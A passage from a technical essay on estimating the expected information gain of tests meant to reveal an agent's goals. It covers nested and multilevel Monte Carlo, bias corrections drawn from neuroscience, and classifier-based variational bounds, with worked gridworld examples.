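α = 2/3 − log( C² / 2V ) / (3 log T)

In their model, C is 0.887 and V is 0.0142, so the formula gives 0.51 for the smaller budget and 0.60 for the larger. Its second term shrinks so slowly that the limiting value is a poor approximation at any practical budget. The term's sign depends on the test. The moved coin has a large V and a small C, and its best α at T = 10,000 is 0.74. An evaluator would do better to estimate C and V from a small pilot run than to use the same exponent for every test. Beck and colleagues fit the constants for one of their methods this way, with 100 samples in each loop.

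Since the root mean squared error falls as T^(−1/3), reaching an error of e requires computing on the order of e^(−3) probabilities. For the moved coin, e = 0.01 takes about 3,400 outer samples with 22 inner samples each, or 75,000 probabilities. Reducing the error tenfold, to e = 0.001, takes 75 million, which is 1,000 times as many. An ordinary Monte Carlo average would need only 100 times as much work for the same reduction.

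### Infinite estimates

The expansion of the logarithm assumed small relative errors in the inner average. When policies are nearly deterministic, the relative error can reach 100%, because the outcome may have zero probability under all M inner goals.

Suppose two equally likely goals have deterministic policies that never act alike, and M = 5. The chance that all five inner draws miss the goal that produced the rollout is (1/2)^5, or about 3%. The inner average is then zero and the log ratio infinite. With 100 outer samples, the chance of at least one infinite log ratio is 1 − (31/32)^100, or about 96%. The formula C/(2M) gives a bias of only 0.1 nats for this test, but the expected value of the estimate is infinite. Raising M to 14 would reduce the chance of an infinite estimate to 0.6%, but the expected value would still be infinite. With ten equally likely goals, keeping the chance below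 1% takes 88 inner draws.

Including the generating goal in the inner average prevents infinite values and makes the estimate a lower bound on the EIG. This is better than discarding the samples with infinite values, which can remove the most informative rollouts. For example, if one goal has a prior probability of 10%, five inner draws miss it 59% of the time, so discarding those samples removes most of the rollouts from that goal, each of which contributes ln 10 = 2.30 nats.

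A little randomness in the policies makes the estimate finite but not accurate. If each of the two policies takes the other's action with probability 0.001, the true EIG is 0.685 nats. An outer sample whose five inner draws all miss now contributes 6.9 nats, and the NMC estimate averages 0.94 nats. This average exceeds the prior entropy of 0.693 nats, which is an upper bound on the EIG, so in this case at least the evaluator could tell that the estimate was wrong.

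Long rollouts cause the same problem as a deterministic difference between the policies, even when each action is quite random. Suppose the agent passes 50 forks like the two in the earlier example, where the coin-seeker turns towards the coin with probability 0.8 and the right-seeker with probability 0.3. In a coin-seeker's rollout, each fork adds 0.534 nats on average to the log ratio between the two policies. After 50 forks, the rollout is typically about 400 billion (e^26.7) times less probable under the right-seeking policy. If the inner draws include no coin-seeker, the log ratio is about 27 nats, although the expected information gain is at most 0.69 nats.

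Long rollouts also bring back underflow, which the evaluator can avoid by storing logarithms and subtracting the largest before exponentiating and averaging. This computes p̂_M(y) correctly, but the estimate is still bad if none of the M goals resembles the one that produced the rollout.

Rainforth and colleagues' theorem gives the T^(−2/3) rate for functions with bounded slope and curvature, but the logarithm's slope and curvature are unbounded near zero. The rate therefore applies safely only when the outcome probabilities have a positive lower bound. A Boltzmann-rational policy with a finite β provides one if rewards are bounded and rollouts have limited length, although the bound may be extremely low.

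### Hidden reasoning as a second inner loop

If the agent writes out reasoning that the evaluator will not see, she has to estimate the numerator of the log ratio as well. For each outer sample, she draws a goal g_n and some reasoning, and then an action y_n. She next draws M₁ fresh pieces of reasoning for the same goal, and M₂ fresh pairs of goal and reasoning. Bartuska and colleagues use the estimate

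EIG(t) ≈ (1/N) Σ_n [ log( (1/M₁) Σ_m p(y_n | g_n, r_nm) ) − log( (1/M₂) Σ_k p(y_n | g_nk, r_nk) ) ]

Here r is the reasoning. Both logarithms are too low on average, so the error in the second raises the estimate, as before, but the error in the first lowers it. To leading order, the bias is C₂/M₂ − C₁/M₁, where C₁ and C₂ are each half the average relative variance of one term in the corresponding inner average.

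To see how large the two errors can be, suppose the agent's reasoning always ends in a plan either to fetch the coin or to ignore it. The agent gets the coin with probability 0.95 under the first plan and 0.05 under the second. If coin-seekers plan to fetch it 83.3% of the time and right-seekers 27.8% of the time, they get it with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, as before, so the EIG of seeing whether the agent took the coin is still 0.1325 nats.

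With ten draws in each inner loop, the second logarithm adds 0.047 nats to the estimate and the first removes 0.044. Each error is more than three times as large as the bias without hidden reasoning, but they nearly cancel, leaving a net error of only 0.003 nats. If the evaluator increases the number of draws for the marginal to 100 but leaves the other loop at ten, the upward error almost disappears while the downward error remains, so the estimate drops to about 0.092 nats, which is 30% too low.

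Bartuska and colleagues limit the sum of the two errors instead of the difference, because when the leading terms nearly cancel, the error depends on smaller terms that the approximation leaves out. This leads them to choose M₁ and M₂ in the ratio √C₁ to √C₂. The total computation is still of order e^(−3) and includes two inner loops.

The second loop can also produce infinite values. If the reasoning practically determines the action, the M₁ fresh pieces of reasoning may all lead to actions other than the one the agent took, which makes the first logarithm minus infinity. When both averages are zero, the log ratio is undefined. For a goal whose policies come from neural networks trained with different random seeds, each of the M₁ draws is another training run, so M₁ will probably be small.

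### Drawing more relevant goals

Most inner draws are wasted when only a few goals explain the outcome. Importance sampling draws the inner goals from another distribution, q(g | y), that favours goals under which y is probable, and corrects for this with weights:

p̂(y) = (1/M) Σ_m p(y | g_m, t) · p(g_m) / q(g_m | y)

This average is correct in expectation as long as q gives nonzero probability to every goal that could have produced y. The ideal q is the posterior, because by Bayes' rule every term in the sum then equals p(y | t) and a single draw is enough. But computing the posterior requires p(y | t), the marginal probability the evaluator is trying to estimate, so she has to approximate the posterior.

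Beck and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. For each simulated outcome, they find the parameter value with the highest posterior density and measure how sharply the log posterior curves there. They then draw the inner samples from a normal distribution centred on that value, with its width set by the curvature. Any mismatch between this distribution and the true posterior makes the importance weights more variable but does not bias their average. An older method uses the normal distribution in place of the posterior and skips the inner sampling, which leaves an error that more computation cannot remove.

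In one of their examples, the experimenter measures a nonlinear function of a single unknown number between 0 and 1, with a little noise. To reach a tolerance of 0.001, plain NMC needed about 100,000 inner samples for each outer sample, while the Laplace-based version needed five, plus about 30 model evaluations to find the peak. At a tolerance of 0.01, the Laplace-based version was about a hundred times faster overall. In theory the amount of computation still grows as e^(−3), since importance sampling reduces C without changing the rates. In the range they timed, however, the best M stayed constant at a few samples, and the computation grew only as e^(−2).

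The evaluator already knows which parameter value generated the outcome, and could centre the distribution there instead of searching for the peak. Beck and colleagues tried this and found it inefficient, since the peak can lie too far from that value. Huan and colleagues report that the shortcut increased the error only modestly in a later study by Englezou, Waite and Woods. They also warn that a normal distribution can be unstable if the posterior has heavy tails, in which case a heavier-tailed distribution may be safer.

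How much of this carries over to goals depends on how the goals are described. The Laplace approximation needs a log posterior with first and second derivatives, which doesn't exist for a list of goals such as "coin", "right" and "wall". The unknown penalties in a gridworld like Bajgar's are continuous, but the future reward Q is a maximum over policies, so it has kinks wherever the best policy changes. Each step of the search for the posterior mode would also require finding a new policy for the penalties it tries.

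Importance sampling itself needs no derivatives. In the example of two deterministic goals, the evaluator could draw the goal that generated the rollout with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and weight them by 0.5/0.9 and 0.5/0.1. The chance that all five inner draws miss the goal that generated the rollout would fall from 3% to one in 100,000. Huan and colleagues describe a scheme by Feng and Marzouk that might suit longer lists of goals. It builds q for each new outcome from the inner samples already drawn for earlier outcomes, without derivatives.

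### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Besides improving each inner average with importance sampling, the evaluator can use multilevel Monte Carlo to combine averages over few inner samples with averages over many. Goda, Hironaka and Iwamoto (2019), in *Multilevel Monte Carlo estimation of expected information gains*, start from an NMC estimate with very few inner samples and add a series of corrections, each of which estimates the effect of doubling M, the number of inner samples.

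For a correction, the evaluator simulates an outcome and draws an even number of inner goals. She computes the inner average a from the first half of the draws and b from the second. Their mean, (a + b)/2, is the average over all the draws. The correction is

Z = ½ · (log a + log b) − log( (a + b)/2 )

This is the log ratio computed from all the draws minus the mean of the log ratios computed from each half. The probability of the outcome under its own goal cancels. Because the logarithm is concave, Z is never positive, so each level of corrections removes part of the upward bias. For the moved coin, starting from M = 1, the expected values are as follows.

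| Level | Inner draws | Expected contribution (nats) | Running total (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2792 | 0.2792 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.0733 | 0.2059 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.0387 | 0.1672 |
| 3 | 8 | −0.0181 | 0.1491 |

The corrections approximately halve from one level to the next, and the total approaches 0.1325. Each level doubles the number of inner draws, and the running total has the same bias as plain NMC with the number of inner draws at the last level included. The method needs less computation than plain NMC because the corrections have low variance. A single outer sample has a variance of 0.54 at level 0 and 0.006 at level 1, where the same draws appear in both parts of the correction and most of their randomness cancels. The evaluator therefore needs about 13 times as many samples at level 0 as at level 1, and fewer still at higher levels, where each sample takes more computation. Under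 suitable conditions, the variance falls by a factor of four per level while the computation per sample doubles. The total computation needed to reach an error e is then of order e^(−2), as for an ordinary average.

Goda and colleagues compared nested and multilevel Monte Carlo at an error of 0.0005, using Laplace-based importance sampling in both. Nested Monte Carlo needed more than 380 times as much computation as multilevel Monte Carlo in a simple linear model, and more than 50 times as much when the model included ten repeated measurements. In a more realistic example with three schedules for taking 15 blood samples after a dose of a drug, it needed about 30 times as much for each schedule.

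The schedules had EIGs of 10.2 to 10.7 nats, high enough that importance sampling was also needed. At 10.6 nats, C is at least e^10.6 − 1, or about 40,000, so reducing the bias to 0.1 nats would take about 200,000 inner samples from the prior.

The advantage of the multilevel method is inversely proportional to the tolerated error. The saving is thirtyfold at an error of 0.0005, so extrapolation suggests that an evaluator who tolerates an error of 0.02 would save nothing.

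Goda and colleagues prove the e^(−2) scaling of computation under two conditions. When the outcome y and the goal g are drawn independently, neither the ratio p(y | g, t) / p(y | t) nor the absolute value of its logarithm can have too heavy a tail. The first condition always holds for a list of goals, because the ratio cannot exceed 1/p(g). The second fails if an outcome that is possible under one goal has zero probability under another, because the logarithm is then infinite with positive probability. Two deterministic policies that act differently are enough to cause this, and the multilevel estimate then has infinite terms, as plain NMC does.

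Both conditions hold if there are finitely many outcomes and every policy on the list gives every action a positive probability, but the exact formula that sums over the list also holds in that case. Multilevel Monte Carlo is therefore more useful when the space of goals is continuous or the list is too long to evaluate in full. Bajgar's gridworld satisfies the conditions because its penalties are bounded and the expert's β is finite.

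The evaluator may also have only approximate policies, which become more accurate with more planning. *Multilevel Double Loop Monte Carlo and Stochastic Collocation Methods with Importance Sampling* (Beck, Dia and colleagues, 2018) addresses a similar problem in physical simulations on a grid by using both a finer grid and a larger inner sample at each successive level. The same approach would let an evaluator use quick, rough policies for most samples and plan carefully only for the few samples at the highest levels.

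## Estimating information from counted outcomes

An evaluator who can only run the policies and observe the outcomes has to estimate the outcome probabilities by counting. For each of K goals, she runs the corresponding policy n times in the test. She sorts the N = Kn rollouts into S categories and uses the frequencies in place of the probabilities. With equal priors, this overestimates the EIG by roughly (K − 1)(S − 1) / (2N) nats.

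### How much rollouts vary

Recent benchmarks of language-model agents show that a few runs can mislead. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran the same agent, built on GLM-5.1, five times on 32 test points. The agent passed 15 of them every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. Its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, so a stable average can hide large variation on single tests. The benchmark's developers chose this model partly because its performance was shaky.

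A stronger agent can be far more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer tasks with five random seeds each. It fully succeeded on all five attempts for 42 tasks, on four attempts for two tasks, and on none for six. Setting a model's temperature to zero is meant to make it always choose the most probable token, but this does not guarantee consistent outcomes. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 web-development tasks passed in only one of two runs at temperature zero.

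Five runs are too few to estimate a pass probability precisely. If an agent passes a test five times out of five, the exact 95% confidence interval for its pass probability runs from 0.48 to 1. Ten passes out of ten raise the lower end to 0.69. An agent that passes a test 87% of the time will pass five runs in a row about half the time, so the outcomes at some of the 15 "always passed" points in *AgentLens* probably vary too.

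The same holds for the moved coin. If the coin-seeking policy gets the coin in four rollouts out of five, the interval is 0.28 to 0.99, which includes both the 0.8 assumed for that policy and the 0.3 assumed for the right-seeking one. If it gets the coin in eight rollouts out of ten, the interval is narrower, from 0.44 to 0.97.

### The plug-in estimate

The *plug-in estimate* is the EIG computed as if the observed frequencies were the true probabilities. With equal priors it is

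EIG_plug = H(p̂(y)) − (1/K) Σ_g H(p̂(y | g))

where p̂(y | g) is the fraction of goal g's rollouts in category y, and p̂(y) is the fraction of all N rollouts in that category.

In the level where a hazard kills half of all agents, the true EIG is zero. But if the evaluator runs each policy five times, the two policies will get the coin a different number of times in 75% of cases, and the plug-in estimate will then be positive. For example, if one policy gets the coin four times and the other once, the estimate is 0.193 nats, more than the true EIG of the moved coin. Because the estimate can't be negative, these overestimates don't cancel out, and the average estimate is 0.063 nats.

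The plug-in estimate can also be too high on average for informative tests. With five rollouts per goal, the estimate for the moved coin averages 0.213 nats, while the true value is 0.1325. When the priors are fixed, the EIG is a convex function of the goals' outcome distributions, so by Jensen's inequality the average plug-in estimate is never below the true EIG.

### The first-order bias

The size of the bias follows from the bias of an estimated entropy. For a single policy with outcome probabilities p(y), Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, gives the exact relation

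E[ H(p̂) ] = H(p) − E[ KL(p̂ ‖ p) ]

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is never negative, so the plug-in entropy is too low on average. When there are many rollouts, the divergence is close to

½ Σ_y ( p̂(y) − p(y) )² / p(y)

The variance of p̂(y) is p(y)(1 − p(y))/n, so the expected value of the sum is Σ_y (1 − p(y))/n = (S − 1)/n. The plug-in entropy is therefore too low by about (S − 1)/(2n).

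The EIG is the entropy of the pooled outcomes minus the average entropy for each goal. The average comes from n rollouts per goal and is too low by (S − 1)/(2n), or K(S − 1)/(2N). The pooled entropy comes from all N rollouts and is too low by only about (S − 1)/(2N). Subtracting one from the other leaves

bias ≈ (K − 1)(S − 1) / (2N)

*The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples* (Treves and Panzeri, 1995) derives this bias as the leading term of an expansion in 1/N, for use with recordings from neurons. The table gives its value in nats.

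| Goals K | Categories S | 5 rollouts per goal | 20 rollouts per goal | 100 rollouts per goal | Highest possible EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.450 | 0.113 | 0.023 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.810 | 0.203 | 0.041 | 2.303 |

For a given n, going from two goals to ten less than doubles the bias, while going from two categories to ten multiplies it by nine. The bias therefore depends mostly on the ratio of rollouts per goal to categories. In the earlier example, with 10 goals and 50 rollouts each, ten categories would give a bias of 0.081 nats.

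A finer record of the same rollouts therefore looks more informative even when it isn't. With two goals and 20 rollouts for each, sorting the outcomes into ten categories instead of two adds about 0.1 nats of bias. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, warn of the same error when researchers compare the number of a neuron's spikes with their exact timing. Timing has many more possible values than the count, so it can appear to carry extra information when it carries none.

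For the moved coin with 20 rollouts per goal, the estimate's bias is under 0.02 nats, but its standard deviation is about 0.075 nats. Sampling noise is the larger error when there are two outcome categories, though bias often overtakes it when there are many.

### Where the formula fails

The derivation assumed that every possible category occurs many times under every goal. This is rarely true with five rollouts per goal, but the formula can still be roughly right. In a useless test with two goals and ten equally likely categories, the exact bias is 0.42 nats and the formula gives 0.45. For the moved coin, the exact bias is 0.081 nats and the formula gives 0.050.

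Part of that last gap comes from running every policy the same number of times. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) derives a slightly different correction for this design than for one in which stimuli are drawn at random. For simple counts, the difference adds C/(2N) to the bias, where C is the chi-squared divergence that also determines the bias of nested Monte Carlo. This raises the figure for the moved coin to 0.063.

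The formula fails when the number of categories far exceeds the number of rollouts. With two goals, five rollouts each and 100 categories, it gives a bias of 4.95 nats, although the estimate cannot exceed 0.693 nats. If the evaluator treats each whole rollout as a category, all the rollouts may be different. If they are, each observed outcome occurs under only one goal, and the plug-in estimate is log K whatever the policies are.

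Some goals may also make certain categories impossible. Panzeri and Treves count only the categories that can occur, which turns the numerator of the bias into

Σ_g (R_g − 1) − (R − 1)

where R_g is the number of categories possible under goal g and R the number possible under any goal. This equals (K − 1)(S − 1) if every category is possible under every goal.

The difference is largest for the best tests. Suppose ten goals have deterministic policies that lead to ten different categories. Even one rollout per goal gives the correct EIG of 2.303 nats, so the bias is zero. With five rollouts per goal, the simple formula would still subtract 0.81 nats. Counting only possible categories gives a numerator of 0 − 9 = −9, and the adjustment for equal numbers of rollouts adds C = 9, so the corrected formula gives a bias of zero.

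If the evaluator instead drew goals at random and estimated their priors from the draws, that adjustment would not apply and the bias would be negative. Paninski notes that such cases contradict the common claim that plug-in estimates of information are always too high.

He also proves a bound on the bias of the plug-in entropy that holds for any number of samples. Applying the bound to each goal shows that the estimated EIG is too high by at most log(1 + (S − 1)/n) on average. With two categories and 100 rollouts per goal, the bound is 0.010 nats. This is about four times the first-order estimate, but it requires no assumption about rare categories.

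### Trials per stimulus in neuroscience

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they estimate how much information a neuron's response carries about a stimulus. Stimuli correspond to goals, responses to outcome categories, and trials to rollouts. Trials are limited because an experiment can present each stimulus to an animal only so many times.

Panzeri and Treves simulated a neuron that fired at random, with a different average rate for each of 16 stimuli, and sorted its responses into 16 categories. They compared plug-in estimates with two corrections. One subtracted the information that remained after they randomly re-paired stimuli and responses. The other subtracted the first-order bias, using a Bayesian estimate of how many response categories each stimulus could produce.

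Ince and colleagues describe a larger simulation of eight neurons that each either fired or did not, giving 2⁸ = 256 possible responses. The firing probabilities came from recordings of rats whose whiskers were vibrated in 13 ways. *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures* (Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues, 2007) reviewed the corrections and recommended combining one of four general methods with a shuffling procedure for responses made up of several parts.

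The table shows how many trials per stimulus each method needed for a small bias.

| Source | Method | Possible responses | Trials per stimulus | Trials per possible response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ince and colleagues | Plug-in | 256 | 8,192 | 32 |
| Panzeri and Treves | Plug-in | 16 | 256 | 16 |
| Panzeri and Treves | Shuffled stimuli | 16 | about 100 | about 6 |
| Panzeri and Treves | First-order subtraction | 16 | about 16 | about 1 |
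| Panzeri and colleagues | Shuffled parts plus another correction | any | as many as responses | 1 |

The criteria differ, since Ince and colleagues wanted a negligible bias, while Panzeri and Treves accepted a bias of a few per cent, about as large as the loss from sorting responses into categories. Still, a good correction reduced the number of trials needed by a factor of 16 or more. At 32 rollouts per category, an evaluator with ten categories would need 320 rollouts per goal for each test, or 640,000 in total for the earlier example of 10 goals and 200 tests. At one rollout per category, she would need 20,000 in total.

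Paninski is more pessimistic about the standard corrections when data are this scarce. He studied the case where the numbers of samples and categories grow in a fixed ratio. The bias of the plug-in entropy then persists even with unlimited data, and neither the first-order correction nor the jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with each sample left out in turn, removes it. The variance does shrink, so repeated estimates cluster around a wrong value and ordinary confidence intervals are far too narrow.

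With 10 rollouts and 1,000 equally likely categories, for example, the plug-in entropy cannot exceed ln 10 = 2.3 nats, while the true entropy is 6.9 nats. The first-order correction adds at most 9/20 = 0.45 nats.

Paninski's alternative estimator minimizes an upper bound on its worst error. With 50 samples and 200 categories, its largest error on one family of test distributions was about half the jackknife's and a fifth of the plug-in estimate's. Paninski studied the worst case, whereas Panzeri and Treves simulated one kind of neuron for which many categories were practically impossible, so their success at one trial per category may not extend to policies that spread their outcomes more evenly.

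### Subtracting the bias

The simplest correction subtracts the first-order bias term. For the moved coin with five rollouts per goal, subtracting 0.05 lowers the average estimate from 0.213 to 0.163 nats and removes about 60% of the bias. The noise remains, and a single corrected estimate can be negative. If all the tests have the same number of goals, categories and rollouts, the simple formula subtracts the same number from each score, so it doesn't change their order.

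If the correction counts only possible categories, it can differ between tests, but the evaluator doesn't know which categories are possible. If she counts only those she has seen, she will miss some and subtract too little, and if she counts every category, she may subtract too much. In the simulation with 16 stimuli, Panzeri and Treves found that neither count did much better than shuffling or even the uncorrected estimate. Their good result depended on the Bayesian count, which sets the number of possible categories so that the expected number of occupied ones matches the number observed.

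Quadratic extrapolation avoids this count. As Ince and colleagues explain, the experimenter computes the plug-in estimate from all the data, from two halves and from four quarters, and fits the averages to

EIG_plug = EIG + a/N + b/N²

The fitted constant is the corrected estimate. Computing it takes seven evaluations but no new rollouts. The method still assumes there are enough data for the expansion to hold, but each quarter of a 20-rollout sample contains only five rollouts.

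### Shuffling the goal labels

The evaluator can also measure how much apparent information arises by chance. She keeps the outcomes of all N rollouts, reassigns the goal labels to them at random, and recomputes the plug-in estimate. She repeats this many times and subtracts the average shuffled estimate from the original.

Shuffling also shows whether a difference is larger than chance would explain. If one policy gets the coin in four of its five rollouts and the other in one of five, randomly reassigning the policy labels gives a split at least as uneven 21% of the time. Those ten rollouts are therefore weak evidence that the policies differ.

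Correcting for bias by label shuffling assumes that every category is possible under every goal. When this is false, shuffling assigns goals outcomes they could never produce, and so overestimates the bias. In the example of ten deterministic policies with five rollouts each, the shuffled estimate averages 0.91 nats, and subtracting it would reduce a correct score of 2.30 to 1.39. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*, which used 100 shuffles to correct estimates from brain recordings, also reports that the method slightly underestimates information when the true value is high.

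Panzeri and colleagues recommend a different shuffle, which keeps the goal labels and rearranges parts of the outcome, so it requires outcomes with at least two features. Suppose the evaluator records eight yes-or-no features of each rollout, such as whether the agent jumped or turned back. She can estimate the entropy for each goal in two ways, both of which treat the features as independent. Multiplying the frequencies of single features gives an estimate with little bias. Shuffling each feature separately among that goal's rollouts and then counting the combinations gives an estimate with about as much bias as the original count. The difference between the two estimates is therefore approximately the bias, and she can use it to correct the entropy for that goal. Ince and colleagues note that this works well when the features are only weakly correlated for a given goal.

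### Bayesian entropy estimates

A Bayesian estimate starts with a prior over the unknown outcome probabilities, which limits how much a few rollouts can change the estimates. A crude version adds one imaginary rollout to every outcome category for every goal. If one goal's policy gets the coin in four of five rollouts and the other's in one of five, the estimated probabilities become 5/7 and 2/7, and the estimated EIG drops from 0.193 to 0.095 nats. But if one policy gets the coin in all five rollouts and the other in none, the same rule lowers the estimate from 0.693 to 0.283 nats. The rule therefore suits noisy policies but gives estimates that are too low for nearly deterministic ones.

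With many categories, a prior that looks neutral can nearly determine the entropy estimate in advance. If every set of probabilities for 1,000 categories is equally likely, the expected entropy before any rollout is 6.49 nats, close to the maximum of 6.91, and the entropy varies little around that value. The method of Nemenman, Shafee and Bialek mixes priors so that all values of the entropy start out about equally likely. It does not require many rollouts per category, but it takes much more computation. In the simulation of eight neurons, Ince and colleagues found it especially effective among the general corrections.

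Panzeri and Treves doubted that experimenters could find a reasonable prior for the full table of stimuli and responses, so they used a Bayesian method only to count the possible categories. An evaluator has similar difficulty choosing a prior if some of her policies are nearly deterministic and others nearly random. Ince and colleagues argue that a method should be judged by how well it estimates information rather than entropy. Information is a small difference between entropies, so an error that is negligible for an entropy can be large for the EIG.

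### Choosing the categories

Merging categories lowers S and with it the bias, but it can also discard information. Suppose the evaluator merges some categories into one. By the chain rule for information,

EIG(original) = EIG(merged) + p(merged category) · EIG(which original category)

The last factor is the information she would expect to gain from learning which of the original categories occurred, given her goal probabilities after seeing the merged outcome. This factor is itself an EIG and cannot be negative, so merging never raises the true score. The score stays the same if the merged categories occur in the same proportions relative to one another under every goal. Paninski uses this principle, the data processing inequality, to justify working with categories, because the information they retain is a lower bound on the total.

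Suppose that in the moved-coin level an agent can get the coin, reach the end without it, or die. These outcomes have probabilities 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15 under the coin-seeking policy, and 0.30, 0.55 and 0.15 under the right-seeking policy. The evaluator could record all three outcomes or merge two of them.

| What she records | True EIG (nats) | First-order bias, 5 rollouts per goal | First-order bias, 100 rollouts per goal |
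|---|---|---|---|
| Coin, end or death | 0.181 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| Coin or no coin | 0.133 | 0.050 | 0.003 |
| End without coin, or anything else | 0.168 | 0.050 | 0.003 |

Recording only whether the agent got the coin loses 0.048 nats of information, because it combines deaths, which are equally common under both goals, with the outcome that most strongly favours "go right". Merging deaths with coins loses only 0.013 nats. At five rollouts per goal, either merger removes 0.05 nats of bias, which is about as much as the coin-only record loses in information. At 100 rollouts per goal, either merger removes only 0.0025 nats of bias, less than it loses in information, so the evaluator would do better to keep all three categories.

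Panzeri and Treves suggest using about as many categories as there are trials per stimulus, which is the most their correction can handle. They also recommend at least as many categories as stimuli, since fewer may not separate the stimuli. With ten goals, these rules together imply at least ten rollouts per goal. With more data, the experimenter can add categories until the corrected estimate stops changing much.

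Paninski's results also require the categories to be fixed before anyone sees the samples. An evaluator who searches the rollouts for the grouping that best separates the goals will tend to find one that separates them by chance, and the bias formula does not account for that search. To avoid this, she can choose the grouping from one set of rollouts and count the outcomes in another, or train a classifier to predict the goal from the whole rollout and test it on new rollouts.

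## Variational bounds

Nested Monte Carlo estimates the marginal probability of every simulated outcome separately, so the inner draws for one rollout don't improve the estimate for another, even if the two rollouts are almost identical. In *Variational Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, Foster, Jankowiak and colleagues (2019) instead fit a single function that gives the unknown probability for any outcome, then take an ordinary average over simulated rollouts. The function is usually only approximately right, but for three of their four estimators the direction of the resulting error is known, so the estimate's expected value is a bound on the EIG.

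An evaluator with a short list of goals and known action probabilities can compute the marginal exactly, so she doesn't need to fit an approximation. Variational bounds are useful when she can only sample outcomes, when the agent's reasoning will be hidden, or when there are too many goals to list.

### Four estimates

The *posterior bound*, also called the Barber–Agakov bound, replaces the true posterior with a fitted one, q(g | y):

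EIG(t) ≥ E[ log( q(g | y) / p(g) ) ]

The average is over goals drawn from the prior and outcomes drawn from the policies for those goals. To fit q, the evaluator simulates many such pairs and adjusts q to maximize the log probability it assigns to the true goals. She needs to know the prior probability of each goal, but doesn't need to compute the probability of any outcome.

The EIG is the same average with the true posterior in place of q. Subtracting one from the other cancels p(g) and leaves

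gap = E_y[ KL( p(g | y, t) ‖ q(g | y) ) ]

A Kullback–Leibler divergence cannot be negative, so the bound never exceeds the EIG, and it equals the EIG only if q matches the posterior for every possible outcome. Raising the bound by adjusting q is therefore equivalent to improving q's fit to the posterior.

The *marginal bound* replaces the marginal probability instead:

EIG(t) ≤ E[ log( p(y | g, t) / q(y) ) ]

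The marginal bound's gap is KL( p(y | t) ‖ q(y) ), and this time the evaluator must compute the probability of each outcome under the goal that produced it. For rollouts, q could be a model trained on the pooled rollouts of all the goals to predict each action from everything before it. The blended policy in the two-fork example is a poor q because it predicts each turn without regard to the previous one, so the bound is 0.265 nats when the EIG is 0.233.

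*Variational nested Monte Carlo* (VNMC) is NMC with importance sampling, as described earlier, but it draws the M inner goals from a single fitted q(g | y) that serves for every outcome:

EIG(t) ≤ E[ log p(y | g_0, t) − log( (1/M) Σ_m p(g_m) · p(y | g_m, t) / q(g_m | y) ) ]

Here g_0 is the goal that produced the outcome. If q is the prior, this is plain NMC. With M = 1, the gap is E_y[ KL( q(g | y) ‖ p(g | y, t) ) ]. With more draws, it is the divergence between the distribution of M draws from q and that of the same set with one draw, at a random position, replaced by a draw from the true posterior. Foster and colleagues prove that the gap never increases with M and shrinks to zero even if q remains a poor fit, as long as the importance weights are bounded.

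The fourth estimate is for policies that the evaluator can run but whose outcome probabilities she cannot compute. She fits both parts of the ratio:

EIG(t) ≈ E[ log( q(y | g) / q(y) ) ]

The estimate's error is KL( p(y | t) ‖ q(y) ) minus the average over goals of KL( p(y | g, t) ‖ q(y | g) ). Either term can be larger, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Foster and colleagues fit the two functions by maximizing the probability that both assign to the simulated outcomes. This reduces the sum of the two terms, which limits the error in either direction.

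| Estimate | Fitted function | Probabilities required | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | q(g \| y) | prior | too low |
| Marginal | q(y) | outcome given goal | too high |
| Variational nested | q(g \| y) | prior, outcome given goal | too high |
| Marginal and likelihood | q(y) and q(y \| g) | none | either |

If the goals are on a list, the evaluator can turn the fourth estimate into a lower bound by fitting only q(y | g) and setting q(y) to its average over goals, weighted by the prior. By Bayes' rule, q(y | g) / q(y) then equals q(g | y) / p(g), where q(g | y) is the posterior that her fitted model implies, so the estimate is now a posterior bound.

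### A classifier as a lower bound

For listed goals, q(g | y) is a classifier that takes a rollout and returns a probability for each goal. The posterior bound then splits into two familiar quantities:

EIG(t) ≥ H(g) − E[ −log q(g | y) ]

The first is the entropy of the prior, and the second is the classifier's cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the standard training loss for neural network classifiers, so any ordinary classifier gives a lower bound on the EIG. *Neural Network Classifier as Mutual Information Evaluator* (Qin, Kim and Gedeon, 2021) proves that training with this loss maximizes a variational form of the mutual information when every label is equally common. If the goals have unequal prior probabilities but the evaluator simulates each goal equally often, she should weight the rollouts by the prior in both training and scoring.

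Training the classifier also averages over hidden reasoning, because the evaluator lets each simulated agent reason and act but gives the classifier only the action. The evaluator therefore needs neither of the two inner loops.

In the moved-coin test, the ideal classifier reports a 73% probability of "coin" if the agent takes the coin and a 78% probability of "right" if it does not. Suppose a trained classifier picks the same goals but always reports 90% confidence. It is right 75% of the time overall, so its cross-entropy is

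0.75 × (−ln 0.9) + 0.25 × (−ln 0.1) = 0.079 + 0.576 = 0.655 nats

The bound is 0.693 − 0.655 = 0.038 nats, or about 0.056 bits, while the EIG is 0.191 bits. Overconfidence makes the bound miss more than two-thirds of the information, even though the guesses are the same. At 95% confidence the bound would be −0.094 nats, which is useless because the EIG is never negative.

If the classifier's confidence were 75% for both outcomes, the bound would rise to 0.189 bits, almost the full value. An evaluator can get most of this improvement by fitting one extra number that scales the confidence up or down. Checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because accuracy is 75% in all these cases.

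### Why the rollouts must be new

The proof of the bound assumes that the evaluator fixes the classifier q before she draws the rollouts used to score it. If she scores q on the same rollouts she used to train it, the score can exceed the EIG because q has been fitted to the noise in that sample.

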